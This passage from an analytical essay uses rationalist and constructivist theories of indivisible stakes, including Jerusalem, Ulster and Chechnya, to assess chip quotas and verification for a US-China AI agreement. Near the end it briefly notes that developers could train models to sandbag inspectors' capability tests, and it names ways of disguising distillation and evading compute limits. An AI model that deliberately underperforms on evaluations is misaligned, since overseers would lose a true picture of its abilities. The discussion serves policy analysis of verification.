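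The odds of the draw also have to reflect the balance of power. *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) studied a contest in which players could commit in advance to a fair coin flip. For a prize of 100, a player with four times the opponent's strength can expect 64 from fighting and should refuse a coin flip worth 50, while a player with one and a half times the opponent's strength can expect only 36 and should accept. Both players in the first pair would do better with a coin that favored the stronger player four times out of five, because it would be worth 80 to the stronger player and 20 to the weaker, who can expect only 4 from fighting. In the laboratory, even the fair coin reduced conflict between very unequal players, contrary to the theory, though it did not eliminate it between more equal ones.

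The two states would have to negotiate the coin's weighting, and each would need to know how strong the other was. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, A knows its own strength, but B thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a three-in-four chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-in-four chance. A strong A will insist on at least three quarters of the stake, less its costs of fighting, and a weak A can pretend to be strong and demand as much. To be sure of peace, B would have to settle for little more than a quarter, although it puts its own overall chance of winning at one half. If the costs of war are low enough, B fights. Finer units would not help B, because it would still not know A's strength, whether the two states were splitting land or weighting a coin.

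### Indivisibility as a bargaining position

Rationalists argue that nearly everything is divisible in principle, and that leaders often say otherwise because the claim can be useful in bargaining. A government that convinces its rival that it cannot compromise leaves the rival to choose between giving way and fighting. Slantchev gives the example of Israel calling Jerusalem its eternal and indivisible capital. The city could conceivably be placed under shared jurisdictions or an international mandate, but a leader's refusal is more believable if accepting either would require winning a referendum.

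Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009) modeled this tactic in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*. Earlier theorists had mostly treated public threats as signals that a determined leader could use to convince an uncertain opponent that the threat was real. In their model, both sides already know everything relevant about each other, so there is nothing to signal. A public commitment still gives the leader leverage, because the leader would suffer politically at home for accepting less than the promised amount.

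Fearon's original example, in which war is worth $30 to each side, shows how the leverage works. Suppose A's leader promises the public at least $65 and would suffer damage worth $40 at home for settling for less. A settlement of $60 is then worth only $20 to the leader, who would rather fight for $30. B can see this and accepts the remaining $35, which is still better than war. A therefore gets $15 more than it would from an equal split.

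If B's leader makes the same promise, the two of them need $130. Every split of $100 then breaks at least one promise, and a leader who breaks one ends up with less than $25 after the political damage. That leader would rather fight for $30, so no split is acceptable to both sides, although many were before either leader made a promise. Tarar and Leventoğlu find that war becomes possible when both sides commit themselves this way. In their model, governments also have a reason to negotiate in secret, before anyone has made a promise that would be politically damaging to break.

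A leader who calls a stake indivisible takes the tactic to its limit by promising the public all of it. This is risky against an opponent of similar strength. If B can expect $30 from war, it will not accept nothing, so A's leader must either back down or offer something else. Slantchev suggests that side payments may make agreement possible in such cases, but doubts that they would if both governments had publicly committed themselves.

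Not every claim of this kind is a bluff. Slantchev describes the dispute over prisoners at the end of the Korean War as all-or-nothing. The Americans wanted every North Korean prisoner to choose whether to go home, and the North Koreans wanted all of them returned. Letting half of the prisoners choose and sending the rest back by force would not have been a compromise. The dispute ended only because the North Koreans gave way on the principle, and the final agreement was essentially what the Americans had wanted.

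### The cost of guarding a share

A settlement that neither side wants to overturn may still be expensive to maintain. Slantchev includes the costs of peace, which many models of war leave out, among the reasons rational states fight. In Powell's account of one such cost, a state that shares a stake with a rival has to keep up the forces that deter the rival from seizing the rest. If the state expects to pay for those forces indefinitely, fighting once to remove the threat may be cheaper.

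In the earlier example, the split of 60 to 40 leaves A 0.12 better off than war would, and B 0.08 better off. If A has to spend more than 0.12 on guarding its share, it would do better to fight. B could offer A a larger portion to make up for this, but peace saves the two states only the 0.20 that war would have destroyed. If they have to spend more than that on guarding in total, at least one of them would do better to fight, however they divide the prize.

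The annual cost of protection need not be large. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, spending 0.01 a year for ever is equivalent to spending 0.20 today. A stake that is easy to divide can therefore still lead to war if its parts are hard enough to protect.

### What rationalists would expect from metered AI

On this view, a chip quota has one advantage over any plan to settle who will lead in AI, which is that it gives both Washington and Beijing something to keep. If they drew lots for the lead, the loser could ignore the result and keep its data centres running, which is much easier than starting a war. A quota could be self-enforcing in the same way as the 60-40 split, provided that each country expected to do worse by returning to the race and that its share did not change the balance of power.

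A rationalist would not expect much benefit from smaller units once some split already falls within the bargaining range. Two states that could bargain over single chips but not count each other's would be worse placed than two that could bargain only over whole data centres but inspect every one. Counting might do more good than dividing, because it would make cheating easier to catch and, to the extent that strength depends on chips, reduce each side's uncertainty about how strong the other is.

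Inspection has to be cheap as well as accurate, especially if the two states expect a race to waste little. Suppose that an AI race would waste only a fiftieth of the stake, because the data centres would earn money in any case. If A's chance of coming out ahead is still 0.6, the shares for A that both states would accept run from 0.588 to 0.608. A deal is then better than a race only if monitoring and protection cost the two states less than 0.02 of the stake in total. Chips would still be small enough units for this range, but the expense of monitoring them could prevent a deal.

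Governments could also reach an agreement without dividing capability into units. If indivisibility were the only obstacle, the government that was behind could agree to stay behind in return for access to the other's models, a share of the revenue or a concession on trade or security. For the agreement to hold, it would probably have to receive this compensation every year, like the dividends from Slantchev's oil company. If governments rejected every offer of this kind as well as every quota, a rationalist would conclude that indivisibility had never been the obstacle and would look for a problem of trust or information.

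Leaders who say that their country must win the AI race may likewise be holding out for better terms. If so, rationalists would expect them to be more flexible in secret talks than in public, and to soften their language when someone offers enough. Rationalists would struggle to explain a leader who, in private and with reliable inspection on offer, refused a share worth more than racing.

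## The constructivist case that indivisibility is made in politics

Constructivists think refusals of that kind are common enough to need an explanation. Fearon noticed that kings could trade provinces more easily than later governments could, and attributed the difference to domestic politics. Shelef and Koo (2021), in *Homelands and Nationalism*, trace the difference to nationalism, which made particular territory part of a people's identity and its loss something worth dying to prevent.

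Scholars who start from this observation disagree about what makes a stake indivisible, and therefore about who could make it divisible. Ron Hassner, a political scientist, focuses on religious belief and the clergy, while Monica Duffy Toft, who studies ethnic war, focuses on the homeland. Goddard thinks identity explains less than it seems to, and focuses on the reasons politicians give in public. Sosis, the anthropologist, focuses on how people picture sacred land.

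### Holy places and their clergy

Hassner's *What Is Sacred Space?* lists what believers get from a holy site: a way to communicate with the divine, a divine presence from which they hope for healing or forgiveness, and a layout that expresses the meaning of their faith. These benefits can't be divided into smaller shares, as a field can, because a pilgrim who wants to pray where a revelation took place gets nothing from the half of the site where it did not.

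Believers also think the sacred is dangerous to anyone who approaches it wrongly, so the community has to define exactly where its rules on entry, dress and conduct begin. In Hassner's example, Saudi Arabia bans non-Muslims from coming within fifteen miles of Mecca or Medina. A holy place also has no substitute. In *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, Dumper contrasts such places with mineral deposits and farmland, which negotiators can exchange, divide or pay for.

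Putting a number on holiness doesn't make holy places easier to trade. In one Muslim tradition, a prayer in Jerusalem is worth a thousand prayers and a prayer in Mecca is worth a hundred thousand. By that count Mecca is worth a hundred Jerusalems, but it is hard to imagine a Muslim ruler accepting an exchange on those terms.

Still, many holy places are peaceful. Four religions revere Mount Kailash in Tibet, but hardly anybody goes to its 22,000-foot summit. Hassner expects conflict where a site is both central to a faith and vulnerable, meaning that believers restrict who may enter and what they may do there, so an outsider can give offence just by being present.

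In 2003 Hassner concluded that neither negotiation nor compromise could settle conflicts over sacred space, a judgement that Sosis quotes and disputes. But Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, analyses two compromises that reduced conflict, in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979. After capturing the Old City of Jerusalem, Israel left a Muslim religious trust in charge of the Temple Mount, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif. Israel's Chief Rabbinate made this easier by forbidding Jews to enter the area, in case they trod on the site of the ancient Temple's innermost room. In Mecca, after gunmen seized the Grand Mosque, Saudi religious scholars ruled that troops could fight inside it, although Islamic law forbids violence there.

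Clergy, unlike surveyors or diplomats, can therefore sometimes change what a holy place requires, but they may not want to. Dumper describes a high-ranking cleric in Jerusalem who lost hope of reaching an understanding with his counterparts and decided that clerical input was an obstacle. The compromises of 1967 and 1979 were easier in one respect, because each time a single state controlled the site and its clergy ruled only for their own followers. A settlement between two rival states would need the clergy on both sides to change their positions at about the same time.

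Hassner's *The Path to Intractability* extends the argument to land in general. As a territorial dispute ages, people increasingly see the land as a single whole, with clearer edges and fewer acceptable substitutes. How far this goes depends on how they saw the land at first and on whether physical obstacles keep them from settling the land. Hassner says such disputes do end, but for outside reasons that nobody can predict. Goddard, Pressman and Hassner (2007) debated this in an exchange of letters, *Time and the Intractability of Territorial Disputes*.

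### Homelands and long horizons

In *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, Toft (2001) argues that talks between a state and a dissatisfied minority fail when the minority demands sovereignty over the land it occupies and the state regards that land as indivisible. War is less likely if only one of these conditions holds, and very unlikely if neither does. The argument does not depend on the land containing a sacred site.

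Toft tests this on Moscow's dealings with two republics inside Russia. Tatarstan's voters backed sovereignty in a 1992 referendum, but in February 1994 its leaders signed a treaty that kept the republic in Russia in return for wide control over its own taxes and oil. Chechnya's leaders had declared independence in 1991 and would accept nothing less. Moscow sent troops into Chechnya in December 1994, ten months after signing the treaty with Tatarstan.

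A rationalist can explain this too. Russia had about twenty ethnic republics, and letting one leave might have encouraged the rest, so Moscow may have worried about precedent and cared little for the land itself. That explanation is compatible with Toft's theory, which only requires that Moscow saw the territory as indivisible, for whatever reason. Toft also concludes that ethnic groups are rational.

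Chechnya had about a million people and Russia nearly 150 million, so the Chechen decision to fight is harder to understand than the Russian one. Toft has also written that nationalists and believers may have endless time horizons. To see the effect, suppose a territory brings its holder benefits worth 10 a year forever, and a war would cost each side 20. People who discount the future by 10 per cent a year value the territory at 100. If the weaker side has a 15 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 15 − 20 = −5 from war, so it gives the territory up. People who discount the future by only 1 per cent a year value it at 1,000. The weaker side can then expect 150 − 20 = 130 from war, and it will fight unless it gets a share worth at least that much. A movement with a very long time horizon may therefore fight when an ordinary government facing the same odds would surrender.

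Toft's conditions suggest two ways to settle such a dispute. The minority can accept something short of sovereignty, as Tatarstan did, or the state can stop treating the land as indivisible. Toft isn't hopeful about the second. In a passage that Sosis quotes, Toft sees no reason to treat a stake that people have come to regard as indivisible differently from one that is naturally indivisible, like Solomon's baby, unless someone shows that constructed beliefs are relatively easy to change.

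Claims to a homeland do change, though perhaps not easily. Shelef and Koo note that few German nationalists still claim the land east of the Oder and Neisse rivers, that Italian nationalists no longer claim Istria, and that almost all Israeli nationalists have dropped their claim to the East Bank of the Jordan. Shelef's earlier research found less conflict over lost land after people stopped describing it as part of the homeland, but people may stop claiming land because the fighting has died down. The German and Italian stakes also became divisible only after great suffering, since both countries had lost a world war and Poland and the Soviet Union had expelled millions of Germans from the land Germany lost.

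### Reasons that rule out settlements

In *Constructing Indivisibility*, Goddard (2009) criticizes rationalists for assuming the problem away by reducing it to bargaining mechanisms, and many constructivists for treating ethnic or religious attachment as decisive. Goddard argues that identity alone can't determine whether a territory is divisible, because politicians use identity for their own purposes.

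Goddard's own explanation is legitimation, or how the parties justify their claims in public. A politician who needs support at home and leverage abroad picks whichever reason works best at the time. The groups that find it appealing become the coalition the politician depends on, and ties with other groups are weak or never form. When negotiations begin, the politician can't recognise the other side's claim as legitimate without disowning the reason that holds the coalition together. If the same thing has happened on the other side, the territory has become indivisible, even though most of those involved only wanted an advantage over their opponents.

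This differs from the bargaining tactic in which a leader promises the public at least $65 out of $100. A leader who makes that promise can accept any settlement of $65 or more, but a reason restricts the kind of settlement a leader can accept, whatever the amount.

| Reason for claiming a territory | A settlement that could satisfy it | A settlement that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| It earns money | Compensation or a share of the revenue | Giving it up for nothing |
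| The country needs it for defence | A demilitarised zone with inspections | A rival army on the high ground |
| Its people want to belong to the country | A border that follows a vote | Keeping districts that vote to leave |
| God or the nation's ancestors gave it | Shared access, with recognition of the bond | Any surrender of title, however small |

The same land can appear in every row. A government that still demands the same land but changes its reason for claiming it from defence to ancestry rules out most of the possible settlements.

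The reasons politicians give for one territorial claim can also undermine another. According to Shelef and Koo, West Germany's Christian Democrats appealed to international law and self-determination after the Second World War, which helped them justify reunion with the Saar and later with East Germany. But once Poland had become a democracy, the same principles undermined any German claim to the land east of the Oder and Neisse. Shelef and Koo add that an ethnic justification is hard to sustain where few members of the group remain, whereas religious and historical justifications depend less on who lives there now.

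### Ulster

For much of the nineteenth century, Irish leaders asked for something divisible. Goddard's *Introduction* (2009) to the Irish case begins with Daniel O'Connell, who campaigned in the 1830s for an Irish legislature but insisted that the Irish crown would remain "inseparably annexed to the crown of Great Britain". Home Rule, which dominated Anglo-Irish politics from the middle of the century, would likewise have given a Dublin parliament control of domestic affairs and left Ireland in the Empire. It would have split sovereignty by subject, without requiring a new border.

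Goddard argues in *Uncommon Ground* that Ulster, the northern province where most Irish Protestants lived, became indivisible as politicians competed for support in the dispute over Ireland's right to rule itself. The best-known episodes fit this argument well. In 1886 the Conservative politician Lord Randolph Churchill wrote privately that if the Liberals took up Home Rule, the Orange card (an appeal to Ulster's Protestants) would be the one to play. In public, he declared that Ulster would fight and would be right. Churchill made this tactical choice in London to defeat a bill, but in doing so he told Protestants that they had a right to resist any Irish parliament.

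Nationalists moved in the opposite direction. By 1913 their leader at Westminster, John Redmond, was calling Ireland a single unit and the idea of two Irish nations a blasphemy. The following spring he reluctantly agreed that Ulster counties could stay out of Home Rule for six years. Edward Carson, the unionist leader, called this a death sentence with a stay of execution. The King brought the parties together that July, but they could not agree on which area to leave out. The dispute centred on Fermanagh and Tyrone, two counties with closely balanced populations. The parties had census figures for every district, but Redmond could not present any permanent exclusion as just, nor could Carson a temporary one.

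Partition physically divided the island in 1921 but did not settle the dispute, because both sides now claimed the whole of Northern Ireland. Goddard (2009), in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)*, puts the toll of nearly a century of unrest at 3,624 dead and 40,000 injured. Elden (2010), in *Thinking territory politically*, thinks Goddard pays too little attention to how the border was drawn. Saying that the people of Northern Ireland should decide its future assumes that somebody has already decided who those people are, and many nationalists consider that decision the original injustice.

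The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 left the Irish border where it was but changed the terms on which each side could acknowledge the other's claim. Nationalists accepted that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted it to, and the Irish Republic replaced its constitutional claim to the whole island with a hope of unity by consent. Unionists accepted that a future majority could rightfully choose a united Ireland. Anyone born in Northern Ireland could be British, Irish or both. Each side could tell its supporters that the agreement respected what they had been fighting for.

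Rationalists can explain much of this case too. Neither the British army nor the Irish Republican Army (IRA) could defeat the other, and the long stalemate gave both a reason to talk. Recognition did not remove the problem of trust, either. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005, and the power-sharing government was suspended from 2002 to 2007. The new language gave the parties a settlement they could sign, but each spent years finding out whether the others would keep to it.

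### Jerusalem

In 1937 a British commission concluded that neither the Arabs nor the Jews of Palestine could have all they wanted. Goddard's *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009) quotes the commission's argument for partition, that "half a loaf is better than no bread". The commission proposed keeping Jerusalem under British control. From 1948 a ceasefire line divided the city between Israel and Jordan, until Israel captured and annexed the eastern half in 1967.

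Israel's position on Jerusalem hardened as its politicians competed. In a summary in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), Goddard describes how elites try to outbid each other with rhetoric and get trapped by it. Israel's Jerusalem Law of 1980 looks like an example. Geula Cohen, who had left Prime Minister Menachem Begin's party for a smaller one further right, introduced the bill, which declared Jerusalem, "complete and united", the capital of Israel. Begin's government could hardly oppose it, and later governments inherited the phrase.

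When negotiators finally discussed Jerusalem in 2000, American mediators suggested very fine divisions, including sharing out the quarters of the Old City and even dividing the Temple Mount by height, with Palestinian sovereignty over the surface and Israeli sovereignty over what lay below it. According to American participants, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat denied that the Jewish Temple had ever stood there. Israeli governments had been telling their public for decades that the whole city was theirs. The negotiators had plenty of units to divide, but no division that both leaders could defend at home without granting a claim they had always denied. The talks collapsed, and Goddard estimates that by 2009 attacks had killed 1,129 Israelis and 4,406 Palestinians.

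Elden complains that Goddard never defines territory and says little about whether Jerusalem means the Old City, the suburbs or a much wider area. The complaint has some force. Israel annexed about 70 square kilometres in 1967, of which only about 6 had belonged to the Jordanian city. Politicians now call the annexed land eternally united with Jerusalem, though most of it had never been part of the city. Elden also doubts that calling indivisibility a construct is much of a discovery, since hardly any theorist of territory believes the opposite. The point is less obvious to theorists of bargaining, who often treat a stake's divisibility as a given.

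Sosis thinks vague borders are an advantage. Many people in the Israeli town of Tzfat told Sosis during fieldwork that holy graves protected both Tzfat and neighbouring Meron from terrorist attacks. Then a suicide bombing on a bus at the Meron junction killed nine people in August 2002. Sosis went back to ask about the attack, and the interviewees kept their belief by moving the border, invariably replying that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders.

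On this view, a settlement should divide the land but leave the sacred idea of it intact. When Jews pray for "next year in Jerusalem", they mean the undivided city of the time of the Messiah, which a municipal boundary doesn't affect. Sosis adds that people sanctify land mainly through symbols, stories and talk, which can change faster than the rituals that sanctify an altar or a temple.

The interviewees lost nothing by moving the edge of Meron, however, whereas people who give land to a rival do lose something. An informal Israeli-Palestinian plan of 1995 took a similar approach to Jerusalem. It would have placed the Palestinian capital in Abu Dis, a village just outside the Israeli city limits, and called it al-Quds, the Arabic name for Jerusalem. Neither leadership adopted it. The events of 1967 also do not fit well with Sosis's distinction between land and sites. The Temple Mount is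 clearly a sacred site, yet within weeks Israel and the Muslim trust found a way to share it by separating security, administration and prayer, without cutting the site in two. The surrounding city, meanwhile, became harder to divide.

### Powell's objection and people who will not draw lots

Powell (2006) cites Hassner, Goddard and Toft, and agrees that it is worth asking why states bargain harder over some things than others. But Powell denies that the answer explains war, because the lottery proof implies that both sides would still do better to draw lots than to fight, however firmly they believed the territory must stay whole.

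The proof accounts only for who ends up with the territory and how much of its value the fighting destroys. It leaves out how people feel about the way the territory changes hands. Many people would see losing a holy city in battle as a misfortune but staking it on a lottery as a betrayal, even if their side won the draw.

Adding this to Powell's model changes the result. In the earlier example, where the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, B expected 0.32 from war and 0.40 from a draw. Suppose B's people would feel the act of drawing lots as a loss of 0.10. The draw would then be worth 0.30 to them, so they would prefer war. If the fighting destroyed only a twentieth of the value, B would gain 0.02 from the draw, and even a mild distaste, equal to a loss of more than 0.02, would lead them to prefer war.

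A could normally solve this by paying B. A gains 0.12 from the draw and B is only 0.02 short, so a small payment would leave both better off than war. But the payment may also offend B's people. Experiments that Shelef and Koo review found that material offers for homeland territory could make people less willing to compromise. If each 0.01 that A offers makes B's people feel 0.02 worse, larger offers make B less willing to accept the draw.

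Powell could reply that such people have unusual preferences, and that war isn't wasteful for someone who would rather fight than draw lots. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that some settlement is always better for both sides than war. Whether such a settlement exists would then depend on which ways of settling the dispute the two peoples consider rightful, which is what constructivists study.

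Another procedure might still be acceptable. In the Book of Joshua, the tribes of Israel divide the promised land itself by lot, because they take the result to be God's choice. A lottery run by diplomats would have the same odds but would lack that authority. People who would never agree to toss a coin may accept arbitration, a referendum or a ruling by respected clergy.

Absolute refusals are probably rarer than the speeches suggest. Sosis observes that most people who say they would die for their sacred land do not act that way, and that some ultra-Orthodox Jews admitted in interviews to being agnostics or atheists. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saudi Arabia wanted American protection but barred Jews from its sacred soil, so Jewish American soldiers served there with identity tags marked "Protestant B". Governments tend to be pragmatic when they need something badly enough. Powell's argument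 may therefore hold for most governments most of the time, although it fails as a theorem about all of them.

Legitimacy also bears on the commitment problem that Powell puts in place of indivisibility. A state that makes a concession worries that its rival will demand more. A rival whose claim has a natural limit is easier to trust, and Shelef and Koo note that nationalists' demands usually stop at the border of what they consider their homeland. Powell's account of 1939 can be read in this light. British leaders made a series of concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what would satisfy him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became convinced that they could not accommodate him. He had justified the earlier annexations as uniting German speakers, but very few Germans lived around Prague, so no one could use that justification any longer to predict where he would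 stop.

### Making a share rightful

A unit of measurement gives negotiators more settlements to propose, but it doesn't give a leader a reason to accept any of them. The careful divisions of Jerusalem proposed in 2000 showed this. The same would be true of chips for a government that had promised its public it would lead the world in AI.

People sometimes find it easier to share a thing whole than to divide it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, discussing Goddard's argument in Duck of Minerva, gives the example of Tuzla, a Bosnian city that avoided major ethnic clashes during the wars of the 1990s. Its mayor promoted the view that residents were citizens of one city before they were members of any ethnic group, and they adopted it. Their attachment to an undivided city helped keep the peace. Dividing Tuzla into equal, accurately measured districts might have made conflict more likely.

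Goddard calls indivisibility "tragic, but hardly inevitable". Politicians brought it about by giving some reasons for their claims rather than others, and their successors can choose differently, as they did in Northern Ireland. That took 77 years from partition, and the leaders who signed in 1998 had to find words that did not require their supporters to admit they had been wrong. It should be easier to act before the reasons become entrenched. Hassner's work on entrenchment implies that how people see a stake at the start of a dispute has a lasting effect on how hard the dispute is to settle, so the reasons governments now give for wanting AI may matter as much as the units they later use to count it.

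## Whether the units measure what states care about

Governments want AI for its results, such as better weapons or faster economic growth. Chips and computing operations are only inputs to those results, as steel is to a navy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had stayed below a limit on training operations, someone would still have to establish whether the limit addressed the danger. A chip's worth also changes from year to year and can differ between two states at the same time, whereas the argument for finer units assumed that every unit is worth the same.

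### What a fixed quota buys after three years

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so a fixed quota of chips becomes more valuable over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the newest estimate of how quickly this happens. It pooled four measurements of the fall in the computation needed for a fixed task, one for running models and three for training them. The pooled rate was 0.92 log points a year, so a chip does e^0.92, or about 2.5, times as much useful work each year as the year before, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5 times.

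Suppose a treaty allots a state 100,000 chips. After three years at the central rate, those chips can do the work that about 1.6 million chips could have done on the day of signing (100,000 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). The figure is about 350,000 chips at the bottom of the range and more than 40 million at the top.

Other researchers get very different rates, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a gain of 1.6 times a year when training data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a rate of 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's Anson Ho makes a rough guess of 10 times a year for training as a whole, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually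 be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What 1,000 chips are worth after three years, in chips at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4,100 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 16,000 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 27,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 million |
| MIRI | 60 | 216 million |

A ceiling on training has to fall at the same rate to hold capability where it stood at signing. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 6 × 10^22 after three years on Tadepalli's central estimate, and to 10^21 on Ho's. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could perform 10^21 operations in about 18 hours. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose control of AI, warns that one consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train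 a dangerous model. Limits on computation would probably be unworkable by then.

A division of chips is less sensitive to progress that both sides share. If A has 60 chips, B has 40 and every chip becomes 16 times as useful, the ratio is still 60 to 40. But suppose better methods make A's chips 2.5 times as useful each year and B's chips 3 times as useful. After three years, A's chips are worth about 940 of the original ones and B's are worth 1,080, so B has overtaken A without breaking the treaty. Methods spread through publications and staff who change jobs, which makes it hard for either side to keep such an advantage for three years.

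### Computation spent on answers

A ceiling on training computation does not cover the computation used to run a model. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every ten tries and its operator runs 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This helps only if the operator can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer program that must pass a set of tests and hard for a diplomatic strategy. When the operator can, extra computation in use can replace some of the computation needed to train a better model. Barnett notes that if such methods made permitted models dangerous, inspectors might have to monitor the models' use as well.

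The number of chips a country owns also matters after training ends. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. If each copy needed eight, a country with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once and a rival with 10,000 could run 1,250, even though both had obeyed the same training ceiling. A quota on chips handles this better than a quota on training operations, because a chip running one model cannot train another at the same time.

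### Capability that both sides can hold

Unlike a province, a trained model can be held by two rival states at once, because it consists of a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send in under 15 minutes.

This ought to make AI easier to share than land, because the leading state could give its rival a complete copy of its model and still have the model itself. It would lose only its lead, but for a government that wants supremacy, the lead is all that matters.

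Copies also make poor compensation in a bargain, because the giver cannot take them back. Slantchev's oil company kept the peace by paying dividends that would stop if war began. A state could do something similar by giving its rival access to a model over the internet, measured in tokens, because it could later cut off that access. It could not do so if it had handed over the weights. A treaty could not rely on a promise to destroy the weights either. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training already leaves copies on many different chips.

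Some developers publish their models' weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that performs near the frontier, costs 40 per cent less and can run on a customer's own machines. Its release gave a new capability to every country with enough chips to run it, without any transfer of chips.

A weaker developer can also benefit from a model whose weights are secret. It can send the model many questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much computation to train.

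In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The advisory also described how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), linked distillation to China's efforts to offset American limits on its chip supply.

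Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Still, Chinese developers have stayed closer to the frontier than their spending would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI data. The comparison is loose, because the lag covers all Chinese developers, not just these two, but a country's share of computing power seems a poor guide to how far behind it is.

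Distillation distorts a division of chips more than it distorts a common ceiling. If neither state may train anything better than the other, neither has much to copy. If one state has 80 chips and the other has 20, the smaller party can learn from whatever the larger one builds, so it gains more capability than its 20 per cent share of the chips would suggest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. At first, this learning accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario rather than measuring them, but they illustrate how little of a follower's progress might come from its own chips.

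### Measuring results with tests

Test scores would avoid several of these problems, because a good test measures what a model can do however its developer made it. But models quickly get close to perfect scores on AI tests. Once two models answer 97 and 98 questions out of 100 correctly, the scores no longer show whether the second is slightly better or far better. Epoch AI notes that tests reach this point too soon to reveal long-run trends, and that developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at real work.

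An agreement that capped scores would instead make developers want low scores, and they could train a model to fail the questions inspectors were likely to ask. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", among the open problems of testing models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think secure hardware could eventually prove that the model being tested is the one in use. They are less hopeful about the tests themselves, because the science of evaluation is still in its early stages.

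### What inspectors can check

Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common purpose. States could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify.

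Baker and colleagues divide the work into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what its owner says it is, and they have to rule out undeclared work, whether on known chips or at hidden sites. The researchers propose six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
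- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The last three could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers develop them further.

Inspectors can also rule out a forbidden training run by accounting for the time of every chip, as Scher and Thiergart explain. They would check a site's records by rerunning samples of the declared work, then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP at full speed takes about 280,000 of them. Inspectors would therefore need to account for 96 per cent of the site's time, or 99.6 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips. Lowering the ceiling to cover weaker models would leave them less room for error.

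Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a larger training run efficiently. Such a group could still reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about three months, so this method suits a higher ceiling than MIRI's unless the groups are smaller.

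Both states will want to keep their code and data secret during these checks, and Harack and colleagues describe a procedure for this. The developer first hands over a short string computed from its data, which doesn't reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them. It then loads the data into a data centre that both states have built and guard together. The agreed tests run there, and only the results come out. Devices outside the chips might be ready after several months of focused work, but new features inside the chips would take years to reach enough data centres.

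### The arms-control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that such inspections can succeed. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because of two properties. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination could expose secrets unrelated to the treaty.

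Nuclear power has neither property to the same degree. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about the host's army or navy. Vaynman and Volpe argue that an inspector of advanced AI models would probably need to see the models' algorithms, training data and planned uses, and that the danger of revealing these would outweigh the benefits of restraint. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

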